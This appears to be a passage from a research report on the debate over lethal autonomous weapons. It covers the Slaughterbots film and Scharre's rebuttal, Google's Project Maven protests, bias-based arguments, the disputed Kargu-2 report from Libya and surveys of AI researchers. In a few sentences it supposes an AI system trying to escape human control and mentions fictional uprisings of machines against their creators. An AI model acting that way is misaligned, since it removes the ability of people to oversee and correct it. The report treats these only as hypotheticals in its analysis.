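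They criticised the forecast most strongly. Weapons of the time could recognise large objects such as radars and tanks by matching signals to a library, but could not assess whether civilians were nearby. They argued that if people cannot tell child soldiers from children playing at war in photographs, a machine trained on the same photographs will not be able to either. They thought such difficulties would delay the weapons the signatories feared, "perhaps indefinitely". Some of their other examples were weaker. For instance, they doubted that algorithms would recognise a particular person's face, although Sharkey, no enthusiast, had written in 2012 that laboratory systems could already recognise still faces.

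Sparrow observed in *Robots and Respect* (2016) that the major powers' armed services had once been quick to distance themselves from autonomous weapons, but that military and policy circles increasingly expected them to be widely deployed. A disputed UN report describes an attack in Libya in 2020, five years after the letter. If the report is right, the letter's forecast of "years, not decades" was a good one.

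Ganascia and colleagues could still be right about the child soldiers, because they were asking when a machine could pick out the right people, while the signatories were asking when it could find and kill people at all. The three scholars contrast the hard cases with "target is moving", a criterion that needs no AI and that an army could use if it did not care about civilians.

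## 2017: the Slaughterbots film and the influence of fiction

### How the film came about

By 2017 Stuart Russell had given dozens of talks on autonomous weapons, but he still felt that few people in power understood the danger he had in mind. He told Crowder (2017), in an interview for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that a very senior US Defense Department official had assured him "with a straight face" that experts saw no risk of the weapons taking over the world like Skynet, the hostile computer network in the Terminator films. Russell worried instead that one person could launch as many of the weapons as they could get hold of, since none of them needs a pilot. He thought a film would make this clearer than his talks had.

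Russell wrote a one-page outline, met film-makers from the effects company Space Digital, and exchanged ideas with them until they had a script. Little of his outline survived. The idea for the opening scene came entirely from the production company, and he thought the title probably did too. FLI, which campaigns on extinction risk, paid for the production, even though Russell wanted the film partly because people kept confusing autonomous weapons with a machine uprising.

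*Slaughterbots* lasts 7 minutes and 47 seconds and has two storylines. In one, the head of a fictional arms company shows a live audience a palm-sized drone that recognises faces, evades capture and carries an explosive. The drone then "kills" a mannequin. In the other, swarms of these drones massacre members of the US Congress and university students in several countries, and nobody can tell who sent them. At the end, Russell tells viewers that they can still prevent this future. All the drones in the film are computer-generated.

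The film premiered at a CCW meeting in Geneva in November 2017. According to Russell (2022), the Russian ambassador angrily asked him why they were discussing science fiction, and said that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. Many of Russell's colleagues in AI thought the film's sales pitch was real. Neither reaction is very good evidence about the technology, because the ambassador represented a government that opposed a treaty and good special effects had fooled the researchers. Still, these AI researchers saw nothing impossible in the demonstration.

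The film soon had millions of views, and CNN called it "the most nightmarish, dystopian film of 2017". Russell was pleased that news articles about autonomous weapons gradually began to use stills from it instead of pictures of the Terminator.

*Slaughterbots* came too late to explain the views of the people who started the campaign, or those of Yann LeCun, who dismisses extinction scenarios but supports a ban. Noel Sharkey had been warning about armed robots for ten years by then, and LeCun had signed the 2015 open letter more than two years earlier. The film could have influenced critics who took up the subject later, although by 2023 many of them were hostile to FLI, which had paid for it.

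The film's argument also differs from Sharkey's. He feared that machines would kill the wrong people, but the drones in the film kill exactly the people their owners want dead. Russell came to think that the campaign's focus on accidental targeting was "a strategic mistake", because it drew attention away from what the weapons would do to the balance of power. He doubted that moral arguments would move governments that distrusted each other's morals, so he appealed to their self-interest. His model was the American decision to give up biological weapons. American scientists warned President Johnson in 1966 that these would become cheap weapons of mass extermination, and President Nixon renounced them three years later, convinced that they would make the United States less secure.

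Breaking Defense's *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones* (2019) summed up this position by advising readers to "fear robots that obey the wrong human." That advice fits the idea that critics look for a human deployer. The film fits it less well because, although somebody must have sent the swarms, the survivors have no one to put on trial except perhaps the company that sold them.

### Established facts and forecasts

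The film's scenario combines five claims, and the evidence for them differs a great deal.

| Claim | Status in 2017 | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The components exist | Established | Established |
| Engineers can make the weapon small enough to hold | Forecast | Small drones and armed drones are both common, but a weapon like the film's still needs engineering work |
| Governments will mass-produce it | Forecast | Small attack drones are in mass production, but people pilot most of them |
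| Terrorists will get it and carry out massacres | Forecast | Armed groups use drones, but massacres by swarm remain a forecast |
| No defence will work | Forecast | False as stated, though defending a whole city remains very hard |

The best-known critic of the film was Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who had led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. He worked at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, and published his objections in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. In *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he wrote that the film "works great" as propaganda but "fails miserably" as an argument for a ban.

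Scharre accepted that the technology existed but disputed four further assumptions, quoted in Mind Matters (2018): that governments will mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence exists, that governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists, and that terrorists can organise large coordinated attacks. He said these ranged from "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful". Russell, Aguirre, Conn and Tegmark (2018) replied in the same magazine that January with *Why You Should Fear 'Slaughterbots'*.

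#### The components

According to Russell, all the parts had existed by 2015. He told Crowder he thought a good team could take a few months to build a single quadcopter that would fly into a building, recognise a particular person and hand them a rose. A miniature weapon ready for mass production would take longer, perhaps just under two years in a wartime crash programme, but it would need no scientific breakthrough.

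By 2019 Russell had told Breaking Defense that colleagues who worked on drones could build such a weapon "as a class project", and that a Swiss government agency had made some as a test and found that they worked. Russell wanted a ban, which gave him a reason to describe the weapon as close, but Scharre, who thought the film was propaganda, agreed with him about the technology. A technical sceptic such as LeCun could also agree without believing that machines would soon outthink people.

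#### The size

In 2017 nobody had publicly shown a weapon like the one the executive holds in the film. Russell and his co-authors pointed to two American drones that each had some of its features. The Switchblade was armed and already in mass production, but it had a 0.6-metre wingspan and needed a radio link to its operator. The Perdix was smaller and flew in swarms, and the Air Force released 103 of them from three fighter jets in 2016, but they were unarmed. The four authors expected an arms race to make armed drones smaller and cheaper. This was a reasonable extrapolation, but a drone with all the features of the film's weapon was still a forecast.

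The weapons in Slaughterbots remain partly fictional. Choussat (2026) writes that fist-sized drones now fly over the front lines as scouts. He thinks engineers still have to combine existing parts to build such weapons, but are close to doing so. Choussat studies military technology at the Center for AI Safety, which also warns about extinction. He argues for urgent action against these weapons, so he may be inclined to think they are close.

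#### Mass production

Scharre doubted that governments would build these drones in huge numbers to kill civilians. Russell and his co-authors replied that armies would build them for ordinary military reasons and end up with huge numbers of them. Once one operator can launch thousands of drones without steering any of them, an army has a reason to buy thousands. They called the possibility of mass killing "an inescapable logical consequence of autonomy". Russell had explained the idea to Crowder by comparing it to Google, which serves a billion customers without a billion employees because its software can repeat a task as often as necessary.

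The comparison shows only that a shortage of pilots would no longer limit an attack. Somebody would still have to pay for the drones, store them, move them near the victims and launch them, and whether a government would do all that is a political question.

The war in Ukraine has confirmed part of the forecast. Cheap drones now cause most casualties on both sides, but Choussat writes that people still pilot most of the small ones, often leaving only the final approach to AI. Russell had told Crowder that nobody could use drones by the tens of thousands without making them autonomous, but armies have since built large drone forces by training many pilots. His point still holds for a single attack by thousands of drones at once, like the one in the film.

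Military writers have taken that possibility seriously. An article for the Modern War Institute at West Point argued that governments should classify armed, fully autonomous swarms as weapons of mass destruction, since such a swarm could exceed any threshold for mass casualties. The name "slaughterbots", which the film-makers picked from a list of ten or fifteen, has become a term in military analysis. The article's author called the swarms "slaughterbots-style" weapons, and Choussat uses "slaughterbot" as an ordinary noun.

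#### Terrorists

The four authors argued that autonomous drones would probably cost less than AK-47s and that using them would not require training, feeding or transporting soldiers. They cited an estimate that Islamic State had a budget of $2 billion in 2015, which they thought was probably enough to buy millions of the drones "if they were available on the black market". But Scharre thought governments could keep military weapons off the black market, and the size of a terrorist group's budget does not show that he was wrong.

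In his final answer, CNAS's *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), Scharre was friendlier than in his first article. He noted that armed groups had just sent 13 homemade drones against a Russian air base in Syria and three remote-controlled boats against an oil tanker in the Red Sea. He expected larger attacks, with more autonomous drones and eventually swarms, but still thought such groups were unlikely to manage attacks that anyone could reasonably call mass destruction.

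Later events gave each side some support. A 2022 World Economic Forum article cited UN findings that Kargu drones, the type reported in Libya, had reached non-state groups despite an arms embargo. So governments sometimes fail to keep advanced weapons away from armed groups. But a faction in a civil war has more money and freedom of movement than a terrorist cell, and a Kargu is the size of a dinner plate. In 2026 Choussat still said governments should prepare for swarm attacks on cities. Scharre's more cautious forecast has so far been more accurate about the scale of attacks.

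#### Defences

The executive in the film boasts that nothing can stop his product. When Crowder asked whether this was salesmanship, Russell replied, "Well, of course, he would say that—wouldn't he?" But he largely agreed with the executive. He knew of a Navy laser that could shoot down one fairly large drone at a time, but doubted it would help against a swarm. The Pentagon had looked for effective defences for more than a decade without any success he had heard of.

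Scharre's list of defences included jamming, microwaves, nets, bullets and other drones. He told Breaking Defense that a growing threat gives more people a reason to invest in countermeasures. Russell and his co-authors replied by citing the German bombing of Britain in the Second World War. They argued that few people have ever had a stronger motive to find a defence, yet after nine months and 40,000 bomber sorties British countermeasures were only 1.5% effective, worse than at the start.

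The example shows that a strong motive does not guarantee a quick solution, but it covers only nine months of one war, so it cannot show that defences stay bad. In the current wars, defences have worked better than the executive promised. Choussat reports that 75% of some types of drone never reach their targets. He adds that jamming stops many of these drones by cutting them off from their pilots, and that it will become less effective as drones become autonomous. Other defences protect particular places well but leave gaps in a city. An army can therefore defend a base against many drones today, but nobody knows whether a government could defend a whole population against a large autonomous swarm.

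#### What the two sides disagreed about

Scharre observed that he and the film's makers agreed about what engineers could do with the technology but disagreed about how armies, governments and terrorists would behave, which he saw as a matter of "sociology, politics, and how human institutions react".

*Slaughterbots* complicates the idea that critics support a ban because autonomous weapons would cause harm through a concrete mechanism. In 2017, anyone could check the early steps of the film's scenario by looking at drones already on sale, but the later steps were predictions about arms races, smuggling and the future of air defence. People who dismiss extinction scenarios often object to long chains of predictions like these, and a critic who supported a ban because of the film alone would be relying on one.

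However, supporters of a ban can be wrong about several of these predictions, and about the scale of the danger, and still be right that the weapons would do harm. If defences stop three quarters of the drones, the rest still kill people. If terrorists never get the weapons, a government could still use them against an ethnic minority. Sharkey's objections apply even to a single robot that shoots a single shepherd. By contrast, a system that tries to escape human control and fails has not caused extinction, or anything close to it, though safety researchers can fairly reply that a failed attempt could also do serious damage.

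### A treaty against mass production

The 2015 letter left open how a treaty between states would stop terrorists. Russell addressed this in interviews about the film. He conceded to Crowder that amateurs would find it increasingly easy to make a few autonomous weapons. But he argued that someone with only a few dozen drones may as well use human pilots, who were still better at the job. Autonomy becomes useful with tens of thousands of drones. An attacker would need a factory to make that many, and a treaty could keep such factories from opening.

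He compared this to the ban on chemical weapons. Anyone can find recipes for these weapons online, but nobody mass-produces them, and chemical companies must check customers' identities before filling large orders. Drone manufacturers could make the same checks. He thought the ban on biological weapons was weaker because it lacked verification and did not require industry to cooperate.

Scharre had argued that a ban would be ineffective or even counterproductive. Russell and his co-authors said this was inconsistent with the historical record. Chemical weapons are a reasonable precedent for limiting quantities, though Russell mentioned that Syria had used them in small amounts. But they are easier to separate from civilian products than drones, since ordinary shops already sell much of what an attacker would need for a drone attack.

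In late 2019 Max Tegmark invited supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to his house in Boston to look for a compromise. Russell writes that they considered a limited ban, which would set a minimum weight and explosive payload to rule out small weapons for killing people. Their precedent was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding ordnance below 400 grams. Such a treaty would have outlawed the weapon in *Slaughterbots* but let the major powers keep developing autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft.

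Russell thought this compromise would be better than nothing but far from ideal, because states would in effect have accepted that machines may decide whom to kill, and manufacturers would keep pressing for smaller weapons. His position therefore overlaps with that of campaigners who object in principle to machines making that decision. Those campaigners could not accept the compromise, though someone who feared only massacres by swarm would have little reason to refuse it.

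FLI released a sequel, *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()*, in December 2021, shortly before another UN meeting. Jones (2021), in *Special Newsletter*, describes a future in which any group that wants to kill a particular population can do so with autonomous weapons. Unlike the first film, the sequel also presented a solution, based on the ICRC's proposal for a treaty prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people. FLI directed viewers to an Amnesty International petition.

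Jones recalled that some people had called the first film unrealistic and technically unfeasible, and wrote that since then "slaughterbots have been used on the battlefield". If the reports from Libya are right, this is a fair answer to the Russian ambassador, who had said that such weapons were at least 25 years away. It does not answer Scharre, who had never said that the technology was impossible. Jones's statement also depends on a broad meaning of "slaughterbot", because the drones in the film fit in a hand and attack in swarms, unlike the few Kargus reportedly used in Libya.

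### Surveys on fiction and opinion

If frightening films make people oppose autonomous weapons, some support for a ban might rest on the same kind of fiction that critics blame for fears of extinction. Ingvild Bode and Shimona Mohan studied the influence of fiction in India for "From the Reel to the Real", a chapter in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (eds. Bächle and Bareis, 2025). In January 2023, the polling company YouGov asked 510 adults their ten questions in English.

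The researchers described four kinds of story about AI in war and asked people which ones they knew. Two of them closely match the dangers that critics treat differently. In "dominance" stories, people get smarter weapons, which they can use to attack or to protect. In "uprising" stories, a malevolent superintelligence overthrows its creators. The other two are about AI as a companion or servant, and about what it means to be human. Of the 510 respondents, 395 knew the dominance story, and between 292 and 313 knew each of the others. Asked which had influenced their thinking most, 35% chose dominance and 25% chose uprising.

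When the researchers asked respondents whether popular culture had influenced their views on regulating such technology, 57% said yes, 23% said no and 20% were unsure. But when asked to explain how, half said they did not know. Another 15% gave unusable answers, including text copied from websites or apparently generated with AI. Bode and Mohan drew no firm conclusion about how far popular culture shapes opinion on regulation.

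That caution is right, because people are poor judges of what has influenced them, and someone who already fears AI may choose to watch films about dangerous robots. To measure a film's effect, researchers would have to show it to some people but not others and compare their answers. The survey also provides little evidence about *Slaughterbots* in particular. Another question listed fifteen films and television series, from *2001: A Space Odyssey* to *Westworld*, but not *Slaughterbots*.

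Respondents most often mentioned three Indian films, *Robot*, its sequel *2.0*, and *Ra.One*. In *Robot* (2010), a scientist builds an android called Chitti for the Indian army, hoping to spare soldiers from war. A rival rebuilds Chitti with a red chip that makes it malicious, and it builds an army of copies of itself and fights government troops. Even in this story of a machine uprising, a person is to blame. One respondent wrote that AI with human-like emotions could become lethal "if put in the wrong hands".

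Knowing these stories has not turned the Indian public against the weapons. Bode and Mohan cite Ipsos polls in which India was the only country where most people supported autonomous weapons, with 50% in favour in 2018 and 56% in 2020. Russell cites a poll in which 61% of adults across 28 countries favoured a ban. Bode and Mohan suggest that tension with India's neighbours may explain why some of their respondents saw the weapons as useful. The polls and the survey had different respondents, so comparing them directly is risky, but they suggest that a country's security situation can affect public opinion more than its films do.

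### Whether the imagery hurt the campaign

*When stigmatization does not work* (Solovyeva and Hynek, 2023) argues that campaigners' usual strategy, making people fear and despise a weapon so that governments will ban it sooner, failed with autonomous weapons. States agreed treaties on landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers after much less than a decade of campaigning, but they had agreed none on autonomous weapons ten years after the campaign against them began.

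Solovyeva and Hynek blame the complexity of the weapons and the way campaigners avoided it. They sort weapons by how much of an attack each carries out by itself and by whether it follows a script or can learn and adapt. A landmine acts alone but follows the simplest possible script. The Korean sentry robot SGR-A1 guards a strip of land that nobody may enter, so it hardly has to tell soldiers from civilians. Solovyeva and Hynek keep the term "autonomous weapon" for machines that adapt and can attack people, a narrower meaning than the one used in Geneva. They point out that there is little public information about such machines and that manufacturers have reasons both to exaggerate and to play down what the machines can do.

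Campaigners needed a simple message, and the phrase "killer robots" gave them one. Solovyeva and Hynek argue that the message then went too far in two ways, which they together call over-securitization. As more groups joined the campaign, experts increasingly acted as activists, and the information they gave became less consistent and more emotional. Campaigners also linked the issue to other dangers, earlier treaties and science fiction, above all the Terminator. The resulting picture was frightening but did not match the weapons armies were developing, so opponents could easily dismiss it. Solovyeva and Hynek do not oppose a ban, but they suggest a more technical debate and a less ambitious treaty.

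The Russian ambassador's outburst in 2017 illustrates Solovyeva and Hynek's point. Russell had made the film to move the debate away from the Terminator, but the ambassador still dismissed it as science fiction. He probably would not have supported a treaty if he had seen only slides, though. Russell's ordinary presentation in Geneva in 2015 had annoyed the American and British delegations, and he suspected that they wanted to keep their military superiority. States with that motive would probably reject a ban however campaigners described the weapon. Solovyeva and Hynek studied only one campaign, so they cannot separate the effect of its imagery from the effect of the weapon's military value.

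Teresa Heffernan, a professor of English who studies fiction about robots and AI, has another explanation for the resistance to a treaty. In her chapter for the volume that Bächle and Bareis edited, she attributes it mainly to money, since autonomous weapons are a new product for a very profitable arms trade. She objects to the cliché that these weapons have jumped from science fiction into reality. She argues that it encourages people to imagine machines with minds of their own and to forget the companies and governments that build and sell the weapons. She also thinks the cliché misreads the fiction, because she takes *The Terminator* and the 1920 play that introduced the word "robot" to be about people who treat human beings as machines.

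Her complaint closely resembles the distraction argument that AI ethics critics make against extinction scenarios. In both, the objection is that stories about machines acting on their own hide the people who profit from them. Heffernan applies it to weapons, which shows that a critic can object to science fiction about both dangers and still want limits on the weapons. Such a critic would have mixed feelings about *Slaughterbots*. The film opens with an arms dealer on stage, the kind of person Heffernan wants people to look at, but it also presents its weapon as science fiction about to come true.

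Timnit Gebru, one of the best-known AI ethics critics, has said that "Pop culture has this huge power to shape peoples' thinking." *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, quotes the remark in an introduction to an article about how American defence officials use films to explain AI. Gebru was speaking about popular culture in general, not about *Slaughterbots*. Other critics who have not commented on the film may have agreed with it, disliked it or never seen it.

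Armed forces also use fiction deliberately. Bächle and Bareis note that some use invented stories about the future to inform their decisions, and that war games go back at least to the 19th century. Most people would judge a war game by whether its assumptions were sound, even if its battle never happened. Scharre examined the assumptions of *Slaughterbots* in this way. A critic who rejects an extinction scenario only because it resembles a film has not yet examined the scenario's assumptions.

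The CISAC introduction warns that talk of Terminators may hide the more practical ways AI will soon affect war, such as through software that processes data, analyses it and supports decisions. Such software has little dramatic appeal, but the Pentagon was already developing it when *Slaughterbots* premiered.

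## 2018 to 2022: Project Maven, biased targeting and the first reported uses

### Google's work for the Pentagon

The most controversial software of this kind was Project Maven, which used machine learning to find and label objects in drone footage for human analysts. Google joined the project as a subcontractor in 2017. When journalists revealed this in March 2018, a company spokesman quoted in eWeek's *Google Putting AI Technology to Work Evaluating Military Drone Images* said that Google was providing its open-source TensorFlow software for use on unclassified data, and that the technology "flags images for human review, and is for non-offensive uses only." Google was also supplying engineers.

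Maven was a targeting support system, not an autonomous weapon, because people still decided whom to attack. People who worried about what armies and companies do with AI would still have had plenty of reason to protest against it, unlike those who objected only to machines acting alone.

*Inside Google's Civil War* (Kowitt, 2019) reports that most employees learned of the contract when a colleague wrote about it on the company's internal network. Executives called the work defensive. Employees feared that it would make drone strikes deadlier and lead to more military contracts. The argument that Google was helping "our" military did not always persuade staff in other countries. Laura Nolan, an engineer in Ireland whose work would have enabled later stages of Maven, resigned. She told Kowitt that Google pretended to be a happy company that organised information while "building several steps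 toward killer drones flying around".

In a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, employees asked the company to cancel Maven and promise never to build "warfare technology". They objected to helping with military surveillance "and potentially lethal outcomes" (Common Dreams, 2018). They also mentioned "growing fears of biased and weaponized AI", according to CBS News' *Google Employees Demand Company Stop Work On U.S. Military Project*. That phrase combined the main concerns of AI ethics and the weapons campaign. More than 3,000 people had signed by April, and nearly 5,000 eventually did. Fortune (2018) reported that about a dozen resigned.

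In September 2017, two months before *Slaughterbots* came out, Fei-Fei Li, the chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, advised colleagues to avoid any mention of AI when they announced the Pentagon contract. In the memo, quoted in Boing Boing's *Leaked memos reveal the deep divisions within Google over Pentagon contract* (2018), Li called weaponized AI "probably one of the most sensitized topics of AI — if not THE most". Li was worried that journalists would use the story to damage Google.

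Meredith Whittaker, who led Google's Open Research group and had co-founded the AI Now Institute with Kate Crawford, was one of the protest's leaders. On 11 April she debated the contract with Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, and Vint Cerf, an internet pioneer who had once worked with the Defense Department. They repeated the debate twice that day so that staff around the world could watch. Greene insisted that Maven did not use AI for offensive purposes. Whittaker replied that nobody could easily separate acceptable uses of the technology from unacceptable ones, according to Boing Boing.

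Whittaker's doubts about AI predated Maven. In about 2013, according to TIME, someone asked her to fund a machine-learning system to predict genocides. She wanted to know how the system would define genocide, and what would happen when its predictions began to influence events. Noel Sharkey had raised a similar question about how to define "civilian". Whittaker also came to believe that "intelligence" was largely companies' name for the data and computing power they had accumulated through surveillance. Someone with that view would probably not expect machines to take over, but would worry a good deal about who was selling them to armies.

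She became known for rejecting extinction warnings only in 2023, so her earlier opposition to military AI cannot have been a tactic for arguing against people who issued those warnings. But she was opposing the Maven contract, which one company could have ended on its own, whereas an international ban would require agreement among states.

In June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published AI principles that included a promise not to build weapons. Pichai later played down the protest, saying "We don't run the company by referendum". Google continued to work with the military on cybersecurity and other matters. Whittaker left in 2019 and accused the company of retaliating against her, which it denied.

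### The researchers' letter

In May 2018 three academics published an open letter supporting the employees. Lucy Suchman had signed the Berlin statement on armed robots in 2010, Peter Asaro had co-founded ICRAC, and Lilly Irani had worked at Google before becoming a professor in San Diego. Business Insider initially counted more than 200 signatures, and ICRAC's *Researchers in Support of Google Employees* lists 1,179 by 25 June.

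Some signatories, including Noam Chomsky, Toby Walsh and Yoshua Bengio, had also signed the 2015 letter on autonomous weapons. But many of the first hundred were anthropologists, sociologists, and scholars of media or law, such as Crawford and Frank Pasquale. They were much closer to what this report calls AI ethics critics than most of the AI researchers who had signed in 2015. The signatories asked Google to end the contract, stay out of military technology, keep its users' data away from armies, and support a ban on autonomous weapons.

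#### What they said about existing drone strikes

Part of the letter's argument concerned signature strikes, which American forces were already carrying out. In these strikes, the attackers may not know who the target is. They act on probabilities drawn from long-range surveillance, for example because a person's movements resemble a militant's. The letter cited two UN special rapporteurs who had discussed the legality of such killings. It also raised racial and gender bias in the choice of targets, "most notoriously, the blanket categorization of adult males as militants".

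The signatories wrote that more accurate image analysis could not by itself solve these problems. If analysts label every man in some footage as a militant, and engineers train a model on those labels, the model will learn to find men. It may match the labels almost perfectly and still put a shepherd who walks into the picture in danger. Sharkey had argued that machines were too poor at recognising things to be trusted with weapons. The signatories' objection would apply even to a machine that recognised everything it was asked to, so a low opinion of AI cannot fully explain their position.

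Their evidence about strikes predated Maven. They named no strike that its software had influenced, and special operations forces had only begun trying it on footage from the ScanEagle, a small surveillance drone. They argued that the American military had a record of choosing targets on weak evidence, and that Google was about to help it choose them faster.

#### What they predicted

The signatories also cited reporting by Defense One that the Pentagon planned to put image analysis on the drones themselves, including armed ones. They predicted that commanders would then come to see the software as reliable and be tempted to reduce or remove human review. The world would then be "just a short step away", they wrote, from drones with authority to kill on their own.

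Only the plan to put software on drones was on record in 2018. The rest was a prediction, with no timeframe, about how officers would behave. It has not come true for Maven itself, which was still a targeting support system when the US military used it in the 2026 war on Iran. A reader in 2018 could reasonably have found the prediction plausible, and more than a thousand scholars signed it.

Crawford's signature shows that her objection to extinction scenarios was not simply that they concerned the future. In a 2016 New York Times essay, "Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem", she had called warnings about superintelligent machines a distraction from the harm that AI was already doing. Two years later she signed a letter that warned of a future weapon.

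Unlike an extinction scenario, the forecast about drones is mostly about people. It requires officers who trust a machine too much and a department that wants to save labour, and anthropologists and sociologists already study such institutions. To accept an extinction scenario, they must also accept a claim about how a machine far more capable than any in existence would behave. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that the danger from autonomous weapons "requires fewer assumptions about the course of technological development" than the danger from superintelligence.

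That is a good reason to be more confident about the weapons but a weaker reason to dismiss extinction, because extinction scenarios also include predictions about institutions, such as that companies will race each other and neglect safety. Some companies had openly said they wanted to build machines as capable as people, and a critic who distrusts the Pentagon's plans for drones could distrust those plans too.

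Suchman and Asaro, who helped write the letter, emphasised concerns other than the forecast. Suchman's greatest concern was that Maven would increase the drone programme's reliance on "profiling and guilt by association", as she told FLI for *ICRAC Open Letter Opposes Google's Involvement With Military* (2018). Asaro, in *Google's march to the business of war must be stopped*, asked whether a company with intimate access to the lives of billions should help one country dominate militarily. For both, the ban was one part of a larger case about surveillance and corporate power, most of which did not depend on autonomous weapons.

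FLI, whose founders were worried about extinction, reported approvingly on the letter and told readers where to sign it, at a time when the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety had not yet made such support awkward.

### Bias and "digital dehumanisation"

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, now called Stop Killer Robots, later made bias part of its own case for a treaty. On a page about race and gender, it pointed to facial recognition systems whose training data favours lighter-skinned and masculine-looking faces. It also cited predictive policing, in which software sends officers to neighbourhoods with high recorded crime, often poor areas where Black people live. More officers record more crime there, and the new records then seem to confirm the prediction.

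The campaigners expected weapons that did not yet exist to inherit the bias of these systems, and wrote of technologies that "could someday be used in killer robots". This is also a forecast, but anyone can check the evidence it starts from, because researchers had measured the errors of face-recognition software that was already on sale.

The argument about bias applies to weapons that pick out people by their appearance or behaviour, not to munitions that home in on radar or the heat of a tank engine. A weapon that fails to detect a dark-skinned person might spare them, while one that confuses dark-skinned people with each other might kill the wrong person. Better training data could remove some of the bias, but it would also make the weapon more useful to a government that wanted to persecute a minority.

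The campaign also described weapons as "tools of colonial and imperial power" and observed that the big producers in Europe and North America had often tested and used them in colonised countries. On this view, the people who suffered most from landmines, cluster bombs and nuclear weapons would also suffer most from autonomous weapons, however good the data and sensors were.

Campaigners later used the term "digital dehumanisation" for reducing people to data that machines then use to make decisions about them. The target profile the ICRC describes is an extreme example, because the weapon kills a person in response to a shape or a heat reading. But the term also covers software that refuses someone a benefit or marks them as a likely criminal. A scholar who had spent years criticising such software could therefore join the weapons campaign without taking up a new subject.

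AI ethics critics mostly study how harm falls on some people more than others, which gives them a reason to care about autonomous weapons that none of the four candidate explanations quite covers. Extinction scenarios are much harder to fit into this way of thinking, because if an AI system killed everyone, it would make no difference who was poor or Black or had the wrong data in a police file. This may help explain why the subject seems foreign to these critics, though it does not make extinction less likely.

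Joy Buolamwini's research on face recognition became part of the debate over autonomous weapons. As a graduate student at MIT, she found that a program could not detect her face until she put on a white mask. She then examined the photo collections used to train and test such software. In some of the most important ones, she said in WHYY's *If you have a face, you have a place in the conversation*, 70% of the faces were men's and more than 80% belonged to people with lighter skin. She published her tests of commercial systems, then turned similar results into a spoken poem, "AI, Ain't I a Woman?", about software that misclassified Black women.

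The poem was part of a presentation to the defence ministers of every EU country before a discussion of lethal autonomous weapons. Buolamwini said the purpose was to "humanize the stakes". The poem presented a finding about existing commercial software to people who buy weapons, years before Buolamwini's best-known remarks about extinction, though nobody has shown that it changed a minister's mind.

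*Humanity's Final Arms Race*, a human rights scholar's article in Common Dreams, made the link from the weapons side, using three standard examples from AI ethics: Google software that labelled Black people as gorillas, an Amazon recruiting tool that marked women down, and a Pittsburgh hospital system that treated asthma as a sign of lower risk from pneumonia. The scholar accepted that people make mistakes too, but argued that a soldier who misjudges a situation does so once, whereas one faulty algorithm could repeat its mistake wherever an army had deployed it across a continent. The article borrows Scharre's comparison with a runaway gun, which keeps firing after the soldier has let go of the trigger, though a soldier can at least stop the gun by breaking the ammunition belt.

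This is a better argument than the claim that machines make more mistakes than people, because it would hold even if machines made fewer. Its weakness is that armies can test software before they use it and correct an error everywhere at once, which they cannot do with soldiers, although they might not find the error in time.

### The report from Libya

In March 2021 a UN panel of experts published a report on the arms embargo against Libya. The panel said that drones had hunted down the commander Khalifa Haftar's troops and supply convoys in 2020, as they retreated from forces loyal to the government in Tripoli. It said the drones included "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive and dives at its target. According to the panel, operators had programmed these weapons to attack without a data link, which it called a true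 "fire, forget and find" capability.

Newspapers soon reported that a drone had killed people on its own for the first time, but the panel had not claimed this. Its statement that the weapon was programmed to attack without a link to an operator describes a capability, and the Kargu-2 can also fly under an operator's control. The panel mentioned the Kargu-2 and remotely piloted combat drones in the same sentence, so a reader cannot tell which weapon carried out which attack. It did not identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2 that was choosing its own targets, or explain how it knew what mode the drones were in, which wreckage would not normally show. STM, the manufacturer, has said that the drone cannot select and attack a target until an operator presses a button.

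It is therefore fairly clear that the Kargu-2 was in Libya, and quite possible that somebody used it autonomously there, but there is no proof that it killed anyone in this way.

Supporters of a ban differed in how much they claimed based on the report. The Common Dreams article was careful about the facts, saying that autonomous weapons "may have killed" people and that the Kargu-2 "might have been used autonomously". It was much less careful about the consequences, saying that the Libyan attack might be remembered as the start of an arms race that could be "humanity's final one". FLI's newsletter treated the autonomous use as established, while Stop Killer Robots did not, although it had as much to gain as anyone from a confirmed case.

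The phrase about humanity's final arms race is a warning of nuclear catastrophe, based on its author's theory that autonomous weapons would make nuclear crises harder to control. So some supporters of a ban were willing to talk about the end of humanity, but they had in mind a war between humans, which governments would start and could prevent.

The UN panel's report came too late to explain the views of Whittaker, Crawford or Suchman, who had all taken their positions by 2018. Specialists knew about the Kargu before it came out. Aguirre (2020), in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, mentioned that armies had recently used weapons of this type in Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh, and directed a doubter to a PAX report on the Kargu. But people who joined the debate after 2021 could cite a reported, though disputed, use in Libya, while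 those warning about extinction had no such case to cite. The UN report did not sway the diplomats, who failed to agree on a ban at the CCW's review conference in December 2021.

### What AI researchers told surveys

Open letters record the opinions of people who wanted to sign. Surveys are a better guide to the rest of the field, although busy researchers often don't respond to them.

For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. In the autumn of 2019, 524 people responded, about one in six of those invited. More than half strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons. They were less opposed to work on other military uses, and least opposed to work on logistics. About two thirds wanted the field to give AI safety research a higher priority.

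Opposition to the weapons therefore extended well beyond AI ethics. The respondents were mostly technical people, and many accepted that armies would use AI for something but objected to weapons, whereas the Google employees had objected even to helping with surveillance. The answers about safety also suggest that people who opposed the weapons were worried about AI in general more often than this report's question might imply. But safety research covers ordinary reliability as well as extinction, so we can't tell from the figures how many of the weapons' opponents thought extinction was nonsense.

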